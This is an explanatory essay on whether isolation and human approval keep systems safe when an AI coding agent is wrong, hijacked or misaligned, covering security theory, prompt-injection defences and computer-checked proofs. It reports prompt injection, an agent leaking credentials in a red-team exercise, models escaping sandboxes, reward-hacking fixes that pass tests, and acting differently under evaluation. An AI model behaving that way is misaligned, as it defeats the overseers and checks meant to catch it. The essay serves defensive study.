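# Do isolation and human approval keep a system safe when the AI model proposing changes is wrong or hostile?

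## The question and the parts of a change process

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, decides what to do next and does it with tools such as a file editor, a web search or a command line. Six cyber security agencies from five countries say in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents pursue goals that a person has only partly specified, plan over many steps, and run without continuous human intervention. Companies use agents to write software, change server settings and run commands. Errors in this work do damage directly, without a person first acting on a wrong answer.

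Many of these companies do not rely on the model alone to prevent harm. They isolate it by limiting the files, networks, credentials and other systems it can reach. Before a change can leave this isolated environment, it waits at an approval gate until a person or another program allows it. This arrangement is attractive because it seems to work whether or not the model is honest. Whether it does depends a good deal on what has gone wrong with the model.

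### How a change travels

Software teams had most of these parts before they had agents. In *Minions*, Alistair Gray, an engineer at the payments company Stripe, describes how the company's coding agents work. An engineer usually starts a run with a chat message, and the agent can read the whole conversation and anything it links to. The agent then works on a "devbox", the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's human engineers use. The devbox holds the source code but cannot reach real user data, the live payment services or arbitrary internet addresses. Ordinary programs, not a model, run the style checks and then a selection from more than three million automated tests. If tests still fail after a second round, the work goes back to the engineer.

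Otherwise the agent submits its edits as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read line by line before anyone merges it into the main code. The engineer who asked for the work checks it, then asks a colleague to review it. By early 2026 Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of these pull requests a week, all without human-written code, into a codebase that processes well over $1 trillion in payments a year.

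The code-hosting service GitHub offers an agent that follows a similar route, and GitHub's software enforces the gate. The agent can add edits only to a single branch, a line of work kept apart from the main code. It cannot mark its own proposal as ready for review, approve it or merge it. The person who requested the change cannot give the required approval either, so someone else must. By default, automated jobs on the new code wait until someone with write access has looked at it and pressed a button to run them. GitHub also limits the agent's input by withholding comments from people without write access and filtering hidden characters out of the rest.

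A change therefore passes through input, drafting in isolation, review, approval and release. Something different can go wrong at each of these stages.

### One bug report, three proposers

For example, a company runs a program that handles card payments, and it has a public page for bug reports. Someone reports that the program sometimes charges a card twice when the customer's connection drops during a purchase. An agent reads the report and drafts a fix on a copy of the program in a sandbox, an environment with the limits described above. It then runs the tests. An engineer reads and approves the fix, and the company releases it into the program that handles real money. The AI model that drafts the change is the proposer.

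Suppose the proposer is wrong but not hostile. It treats two charges of the same amount to the same card within a minute as a duplicate, and its fix drops one of them. The tests pass because none covers a customer who buys two identical tickets in a row. The company loses money on every such sale. Because nobody chose where to put the mistake, another test, a second reader or a trial release to a few customers each has a fair chance of exposing it.

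In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues reserve the word "mistake" for this case, where an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. They expect standard safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and the remedies they list include verifying an action before it takes effect and releasing in stages. They therefore leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper. However, they are concerned with harm large enough to significantly hurt humanity, and they concede that human error rarely causes such harm partly because the threshold is so high. A payments company can lose a great deal of money well below that threshold, so the argument offers it little reassurance.

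Now suppose the report contains a passage written for the model instead of the engineers, and the model follows it. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in a model's input and the model treats it as an instruction. The proposer is now hijacked. It may fix the double charge correctly but add a second change that serves the outsider. The process now has to stop the outsider from using the agent's powers through that text, and the reviewer has to look for changes that nobody requested. The outsider can also try again with another report.

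*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the model cannot just learn to ignore such text. In SQL injection, attackers entered database commands where a website expected data. Engineers largely solved the problem with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the company's instructions and the stranger's report as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training and labelling can make the model more likely to treat the report as data, but they don't build that separation into the underlying technology.

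David C therefore thinks engineers may never eliminate prompt injection the way they could SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged component that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. He advises assuming that an attacker can do whatever the model's tools allow, and designing for that.

In the remaining case, the bug report is harmless and no outsider is involved, but the proposer is misaligned: it pursues an aim that its users did not set. For example, training may have left it with a drive to pass tests whether or not the program works. It then writes a fix that passes every test, even though it has the information to see that some customers will still pay twice. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, but that hold up under human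 scrutiny. Their definition of misalignment also covers harm that the system does not try to hide, so a misaligned proposer need not be a schemer.

Cleaning the input does nothing against such a proposer. It has read the code and the tests, and it takes part in every run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, in which case a good record in trials is weak evidence. The company also has to discount the proposer's description of the change and any tests it wrote. Google DeepMind's researchers treat the model as an "untrusted insider", a category from computer security.

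Security engineers have long distinguished between accident and malice. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) describes a reliable program as one that withstands the random errors of "Murphy's computer". A secure program has to withstand "Satan's computer", a phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham, where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail as badly as possible and at the worst moment. This distinction affects how to interpret the rate at which reviewers catch bugs. If engineers catch nine in ten ordinary bugs, that rate holds for an honest proposer, whose bugs are ordinary. But a hostile proposer may search for the kind of flaw the engineers miss, and the rate is then a poor guide to how often they will catch it.

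In practice the three cases overlap. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that less capable models misread situations more often, while more capable ones make fewer errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody had thought to write down. The agencies' guidance gives a similar example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts, which could be called either a misunderstanding or a wrong aim. The payments engineer receives the same thing from all three proposers, a set of edits with a description attached, and usually cannot tell which of them sent it. If the process is adequate only for honest error, the company is exposed to the other two cases and gets no warning of it.

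### Safeguards that do not depend on the model

A model-level safeguard shapes or screens the model's behaviour. Examples include training, written instructions and classifiers, which are programs that sort text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable. A structural safeguard is part of how the process is built, and its designers intend it to work whatever the model is trying to do. Examples include a devbox's lack of a network connection and GitHub's rule that the agent's account cannot merge.

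Anthropic explains the preference for structure by pointing out that models are probabilistic, so training and screening "shape only what the agent tends to do". A credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from there, whether through a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. On a prompt injection benchmark, Anthropic found that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded only about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. An attacker could make repeated attempts through a public bug page, since it accepts any number of reports.

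In a controlled exercise in February 2026, one of Anthropic's researchers tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent routine-looking instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Its model-level defences check whether an action matches what the user wants, and because the request came from the user, there was nothing unusual for them to detect. The engineers concluded that only limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data work in such a situation.

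Academic work has moved the same way. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, judge that training and prompting give some protection but no guarantees, and they look to the design of the surrounding system for stronger protection. They count filters that use a second AI model as part of that system, but say these filters cannot guarantee to stop every attack either, which makes the filters more like model-level safeguards. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* and find that work using many different terms shares the idea that agents are safer when boundaries are explicit and "enforced structurally, rather than left to prompt instructions alone".

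Companies also have an economic reason to rely on structure. Stripe lets its agents run with full permissions and no confirmation prompts because the devbox contains them, and one engineer can run several at once. Where structure works, the company doesn't have to determine whether each new model is trustworthy, a judgment that testing may get wrong.

Human approval belongs partly to each side of this division. The requirement for approval is structural, since GitHub can block its agent's changes until a person acts. The person's decision is a matter of judgement, and no setting can ensure that they have understood the change.

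### Where isolation stops

The blast radius of a system is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic splits an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the size of the damage. It reports that better models and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with capability and access. Isolation caps the damage. Stripe writes that an agent's mistakes stay within "the limited blast radius of one devbox".

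That is true only while the code stays on the devbox, and the code is written to run elsewhere. Once the engineer approves the fix for double charges, the same lines run inside the payments program with its access to cards and money, so their blast radius is now the program's. The sandbox limited what the proposer could do while drafting but didn't make the draft safe to run outside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even if a coding agent asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, a hijacked agent can cause harm without taking those actions itself, by putting harmful code in what the user later accepts.

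Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' general rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. A bug-fixing agent cannot follow this rule fully, because its purpose is to change the payments program in response to strangers' reports. In the safest design they consider for a coding agent, a separate model without tools reduces outside material to a strictly formatted description, and the agent receives only that description. They accept that this makes the agent less useful. The loss would be greater for bug reports than for most inputs, because much of a report's value lies in the reporter's own account of what happened.

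David C passes on a simpler principle from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A member of the public may not edit the payments program, so an agent that has read their report should not be able to either. The gate formally respects this principle, because the agent only proposes the change and the engineer, who has the right to make it, does so. But the report has shaped the proposal, and the engineer's approval turns it into an act of the company. If the engineer does not really examine the proposal, the person who wrote the report is in effect using the engineer's authority.

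Jing and colleagues give each interface in an agent system a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may cross it, and they count a crossing as a violation only when it exceeds the contract. By this definition, the hijacked case involves a violation early on, when the model starts treating the bug report as a command instead of information. The honest error involves no violation, because the faulty fix has full permission to cross every boundary, yet customers still get free tickets. An approved change leaves isolation by design, so only the quality of the approval, including any automated checks that feed into it, can then protect the live system.

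The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A change to live payment code is hard to put in that category. Stripe's figures from a few months earlier show how far practice had already gone beyond this advice.

### Four questions

Whether isolation and approval protect the payments company depends on four things: whether the isolation boundary holds, whether every change goes through human approval, whether the reviewer can tell good changes from bad ones, and whether a mistake can be stopped or undone.

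The boundary matters because everything so far depends on the proposer staying in the sandbox until someone releases its work. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved, and other isolation failures followed in 2026.

A sound sandbox and a careful engineer cannot stop a change that never reaches the engineer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline's coding tool in February 2026. The outsider used a release credential that had been exposed after Cline let an agent with broad tool access read public issue reports. The release did not go through review, so nobody had approved it. The added software was harmless, but mostly by luck.

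When a change reaches a reviewer, the result depends on the reviewer's skill and attention. Anthropic relied on human approval for its coding agent partly because most users are developers who can read the commands they are approving. It chose a sealed virtual machine for its office agent, whose users often can't read them. Even expert reviewers pay less attention as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that a hijacked coding agent has many ways to introduce malicious behaviour that users would struggle to detect, so skill at finding ordinary bugs may not be enough.

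The last question is what happens after the other protections have failed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want human approval before actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records, and they want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions those are. They also ask organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency. How much reversibility helps depends on whether the model is wrong or hostile. If the fix wrongly drops the second of two genuine purchases, the company can restore the previous version of the program once someone notices the shortfall, and perhaps bill the customers. If a hostile change has sent card numbers outside the company, restoring the program stops further losses but doesn't recover the numbers already sent.

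## What security theory guarantees about isolation

Decades before AI agents existed, computer scientists were asking whether an isolation boundary can hold. In the early 1970s, many people shared one large computer and ran programs written by strangers. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives private data to such a program, which he called a service. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files without permission. Lampson asked how to stop it from leaking the data the customer had given it.

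The confinement problem, as Lampson called it, is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. The program need not work properly under confinement, but it must not leak. A service can also hurt a customer by doing its job badly, and Lampson saw no general technical remedy for that "short of program certification". Bad work at least produces wrong output that the customer can point to, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The payments company faces both problems, and confinement addresses only leaks, not bad work such as a fix that gives away every second ticket.

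### Ways out of a confined program

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places, such as files, where the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are the ones the service needs for its work. His example was the bill, which the service's owner also sees. Covert channels are side effects that nobody designed to carry information. For instance, a service that makes the computer busier or less busy gives a signal to any program that can observe the machine's performance. Lampson pointed out that information can get through however small this effect is, unless it is zero.

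Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would ensure confinement, but Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because programs depend on the operating system's supervisor for basic services such as opening a file. His workable rule lets a confined program call other programs only if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The supervisor then becomes a trusted component, meaning that its failure would break the guarantee. Its designers have to list and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system. For covert channels, he offered the less demanding option of limiting their capacity and accepting some leakage. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead,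 but that closing covert channels slowed the system unreasonably.

Covert channels matter less to the payments company if its sandbox, like Stripe's devboxes, holds no real customer data. The bigger problem is the legitimate channel, the pull request. Lampson noted that restricting the form of the bill could limit it to carrying a few bits or tens of bits. A pull request a few hundred lines long carries many thousands of bits chosen by the proposer, and the payments program will execute them. Lampson's full remedy for the bill was to let the customer calculate it from a published specification. That doesn't work for a bug fix, because an engineer who already knew exactly what the new code should be would not need the agent.

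### A check that every request must pass

Around the same time, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (James P. Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report, found that commercially available systems could not do this safely. Their designers had assumed a "benign environment", so the controls could contain accidents but not attacks.

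The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

Any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must meet the first and third requirements itself.

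Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. If the supervisor itself counts as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Attack teams had also broken in several times. Anderson put little weight on failed attacks, because a team that finds no way in has not shown that the system is secure.

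GitHub's rule that an agent's account cannot merge works much like a reference monitor. The agent must be unable to change the rule, and every route into the live program must pass through it. The second condition failed in Cline's unauthorised release, which bypassed review. The third condition is that a reference monitor must be simple enough to verify. The rule can meet it because it only checks whether an authorised person has approved a change, but that person's judgement cannot.

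Even careful designers could not build a large system without flaws, so *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles that make flaws rarer and less serious. It described them as warnings, not absolute rules. One of them, least privilege, gives each program and user only the rights the job requires. The agent that fixes the double charge needs the source code and the tests, but not card numbers or the right to release software. This limits the damage the agent can do, whatever it intends.

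Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. GitHub applies this principle by not counting the requester's own approval. A second engineer's approval adds little if both engineers rely on the proposer's description of the change, because one false description can then mislead both.

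Saltzer and Schroeder also explained that security is hard to prove because its goal is negative. The system must prevent every unauthorised use, so a proof has to cover every possible threat.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave this negative goal an exact form. In their definition, as Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it, one party is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs that the second later sees. To test this, imagine running the system twice, once normally and once with all the first party's actions deleted. The second party must be unable to tell the two runs apart. In Rushby's notation, a system is secure if the following holds for every sequence of actions α and every further action *a*:

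test(α, *a*) = test(purge(α, dom(*a*)), *a*)

Here dom(*a*) is the party that performs *a*, and test(α, *a*) is the output that party receives when it performs *a* after the sequence of actions α. The purge function deletes from α every action by a party that must not influence dom(*a*).

Suppose the agent rewrites a file, a customer buys a ticket, the agent runs the tests, and the customer asks for a receipt. Purging removes the agent's two actions and leaves the purchase, and the receipt must be the same with or without those actions. If the equation holds for every possible sequence, no draft can affect a customer while it stays in the sandbox, and the company can be sure of this without knowing anything about the model. The equation can also protect secrets in the other direction. If the live payments system cannot influence anything the agent sees, the agent cannot learn card numbers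 from it and leak them.

Nobody can try every sequence, so Rushby uses an "unwinding theorem" that replaces the equation with three conditions an engineer can check against a design one action at a time. The outputs a party receives must depend only on its own view of the system. Two states that look the same to that party must still look the same after any one action. An action by anyone barred from influencing that party must leave its view unchanged. However, the theorem covers only the outputs that the mathematical model includes. If the model leaves out how long a reply takes, a system can satisfy the equation and still leak information through timing.

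When the engineer merges the fix, the agent is supposed to influence the payments program, so plain noninterference no longer applies. Rushby's report covers policies that let one party influence another only through a go-between. His main example is an encryption controller that must send the body of every message through an encryption unit before it reaches the network. In the payments company, the reviewer is the go-between, so an action by the agent may affect customers only if the reviewer acts in between.

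This rules out a secret route from the sandbox to the live program, but not the faulty fix, because the reviewer did act before the free tickets began. In a footnote about the encryption unit and its bypass, Rushby writes that it is "a separate problem to specify what those components must do". Even the definition was hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of go-betweens was incorrect. Rushby argued that a later theorem by two other researchers was also wrong, so he had a computer check his own proof.

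### Six patterns against prompt injection

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this approach to language models with six patterns, each of which restricts what the agent can do in order to limit the effects of hostile text.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Little, if every listed action is safe | Most of its flexibility |
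| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email | The ability to choose a step in light of earlier results |
| Map-reduce | Separate models read one document each and return a constrained answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged | Tasks that do not split into separate pieces |
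| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles outside data only as sealed variables, which a model without tools fills in | Change what is inside a variable | Tasks that are hard to plan without seeing the data |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on outside data | Change the data that the program handles | Tasks it cannot express as a program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Distort the earlier step, such as a database query | Answers that respond to details in the prompt |

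The table describes the drawbacks qualitatively because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not measure them. They expect the planning patterns to limit an email assistant only slightly, because it rarely needs an outsider's text to choose its next step. The patterns would limit a bug-fixing agent more, because it often has to read the report and the code before it can choose which files to change.

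A fixed plan would also protect the payments company less than it protects an email user. Suppose the plan is to read the report, edit the code, run the tests and open a pull request. An attacker can do harm through the content of the edit without changing any of these steps. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend that coding agents use the strict interface described earlier, which keeps free text away from the agent.

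### CaMeL and the cost of tracking data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that protects the data as well as the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks those labels against a set of policies before every tool call.

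For example, an engineer might ask the agent to email a status update to the person who reported a bug. Text in the report might cause the quarantined model to return someone else's address. The interpreter still records that the address came from the report, so a policy can block internal data from being sent to that address.

CaMeL aims to guarantee that outside text cannot add a step to the program or move data where the policies forbid it, even if the text completely fools the quarantined model. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy user request, a correct interpreter and suitable policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python features make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. It also notes that an ordinary sandbox that allows email cannot distinguish a harmless message from one that carries secrets, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message based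 on where its contents came from.

Published accounts disagree about how much this reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places hostile instructions in the results of an agent's tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks at "comparable task performance", and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the reduction as "comparatively modest". The results in *AutoDojo* (2026) are more mixed. Across nine combinations of a model with either CaMeL or another defence, DRIFT, agents completed between 26% and 67% of their tasks when no attack was under way. The benchmark's standard attacks succeeded at most 6.4% of the time. Without a defence, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63% of its tasks, and the same attacks succeeded 50% of the time.

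Part of the disagreement may come from how strictly each test enforced the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when the policy checks were on, but that task completion collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. In those runs, separating the planner from the reader did little to stop attacks without the data policies, and the policies caused the drop in task completion. That drop may not be permanent. In the same comparison, the system RANDORI kept near-perfect security without losing tasks, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects CaMeL to lose fewer tasks as models get better at planning and writing code.

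*APEX* (October 2026) is a defence that checks each action just before it takes effect. Attacks on it succeeded 0% of the time on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth, and the agents still completed their tasks at a high rate. But its guarantee does not cover harm that occurs when the user has authorised both the action and the use of outside information, such as an authorised email reply whose content an attacker controls.

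*The LLMbda Calculus* finds a similar remaining gap in four independent systems and treats it as a limit of any defence that works by tracking information. The payments company's bug fix falls within this gap. The engineer asked the agent to change the code based on the report, so a harmful change that follows from the report may count as authorised.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) think stricter isolation cannot remove this difficulty. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head approved it. An agent can be fooled if it believes such claims, but ignoring all outside claims would mean ignoring real approvals too. They argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

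The argument assumes that the agent cannot verify the claim. If the company can look up the approval in its own records, it avoids the dilemma in that case. It could also check a report of a double charge against its transaction log. This could confirm that the bug exists, but not that the agent's fix is safe.

### Is containment undecidable?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle for a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program and input.

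No procedure can always determine whether a program would harm humans, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. For any program T, one could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Under that assumption, no procedure could correctly judge every case the machine might present.

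*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Rice's theorem, which extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's description, such as its number of states. A company can likewise check whether a sandbox's settings allow a network connection without predicting what the model inside will do.

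The main reply is that engineers don't need a test that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, draws a comparison with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers can write a particular program so that they can prove things about it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that they don't have to prove each program safe separately. If a finite set of models and operations provably has a desired property, engineers can combine them into infinitely many systems that are guaranteed to have it too.

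The impossibility proof also depends on a strict definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control that blocks the machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. A gate can instead reject every change it cannot establish is safe. It will reject some harmless changes, but the halting problem does not make such a gate impossible, and proof checkers work on this principle.

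Researchers still disagree about whether a system restricted enough to verify would be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within such limits. CSER answers that real problems are not arbitrary, so even a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs. It concedes that such a system could still be too complex to predict in practice. The payments company has the much smaller task of judging one fix to one program. Undecidability does not prevent that, although the company still has to state what a safe fix is.

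### What every guarantee assumes

A guarantee about isolation rests on conditions that the guarantee itself cannot establish:

- The policy expresses what people actually want. The APEX guarantee, for example, assumes that the system has translated the user's task faithfully into a list of permitted effects.
- The designers have identified every channel that matters, including timing and the load on shared machines.
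- Every route out passes through the check. Saltzer and Schroeder include the routes a system uses during start-up, recovery and maintenance.
- The trusted components work correctly and nobody has altered them. Anderson extended this to compilers, the tools that turn source code into running programs, because a compromised one could insert a hidden way past the controls.
- Shared components do not carry information between the parties that use them. Saltzer and Schroeder treated every shared mechanism as a potential path, and shared services have since become routes out of real sandboxes.
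- The system knows who is making each request. A stolen credential defeats a perfect list of permissions.
- The hardware works, and attackers cannot reach the machines or the connections between them.
- The running system matches the design that the engineers analysed. Anderson wanted a separate certification of this for each system.
- Whoever releases work from isolation can recognise what is safe to release.

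## Changes that can be checked without trusting their author

Whoever releases a change from isolation has to recognise whether it is safe, and for some kinds of work they can do this without trusting the author. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but anyone can quickly check two proposed factors by multiplying them, even if a liar supplied them. If an AI model could supply evidence of safety that was this easy to check with every change, the payments company would not need to know whether the model was wrong, hijacked or misaligned.

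### A large search and a small checker

Mathematicians can now check some very large proofs without trusting their authors. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Someone writes a statement, and a person, an automatic routine or an AI model searches for a proof. Lean expands the result into a long series of elementary steps, and a component called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as a small trusted component that has to check every proof.

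The search for a proof can be huge and unreliable, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof that results. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), insists that the kernel must reject faulty proofs on its own, whatever the software around it does. Anderson's panel wanted the same thing from a reference monitor, which had to be small enough for engineers to analyse completely.

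In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, and the only mathematical help from people was an occasional high-level instruction.

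In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original human proof at about 15,000 pages. Agents wrote the Lean version in 24 days, and it has 43.1 million lines. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take sixteen months.

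Translating the argument into Lean also exposed problems in the published work, 34 of them noteworthy. The most substantial, which expert readers had missed, concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains.

### Proof-carrying code

Programs can come with proofs too. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how an operating system could safely run a program from an untrusted source. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, developed the method, which has four steps:

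1. The party that will run the code publishes a safety policy, a formal statement of what it counts as safe.
2. The author writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiving party works out from the code itself what the proof has to establish, and checks that the author's proof establishes it.
4. If the check succeeds, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

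The third step prevents the author from substituting a proof of something easier. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula tried this on packet filters, small programs that run inside the operating system and select which network messages an application receives. The filters ran ten times faster than equivalent ones that the system had to interpret and check as they ran. The proof protected the operating system by showing that a filter used only the parts of memory the policy allowed. A filter that selected the wrong messages would also have passed, so the proof did not protect the application's user.

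Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size because finding the proofs was too hard. AI models have since become good at finding proofs, but it still takes a lot of computation. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens of model output.

### When the checker is wrong

Even a small checker can contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because one check was missing. An outdated version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura and colleagues had a fix ready an hour after a user reported the kernel bug.

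Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Contrary evidence appeared within days. An OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cyber security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that nanoda, an independent checker, caught every one the system found.

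Lean's developers now also prove that checkers are correct. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude, closely supervised by Breitner, wrote a checker called con-leche and proved it consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. A compiler fault could still make con-leche misbehave, so the developers also have a version in another language, Rust. The same fault is unlikely to affect both.

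The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever model wrote them. For serious threats, its section *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file, and comparator uses a sandbox to prepare the submitted proof for checking. It then runs one or more checkers outside the sandbox and confirms that the proof is of the trusted statement. It also limits the proof to a permitted list of axioms.

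The sandbox is necessary because code in a Lean proof can do anything on the computer that builds it, so even this check relies on isolation. The check can also require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that an ordinary machine ran out of memory while building the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The build succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

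### What a valid proof leaves open

According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean accepts its proof and nothing looks wrong.

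How much people have to check depends on the statement, however long the proof is. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two to state, and a comparator confirmed that the agents' version matches the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts check. The essential definitions for the classification take about 5,600 lines and include the 26 sporadic groups, exceptional cases that belong to no infinite family. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

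People can also assume that a proof covers more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released about 290 theorems with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed could easily think the main theorem had been checked.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may give no confidence in the written argument it came from, because an AI can change the meaning while translating. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, though it can still establish its own formal statement. A payments engineer likewise has to treat the proposer's description of a change as unsupported by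 the proof that comes with it.

### A specification that a harmful change would meet

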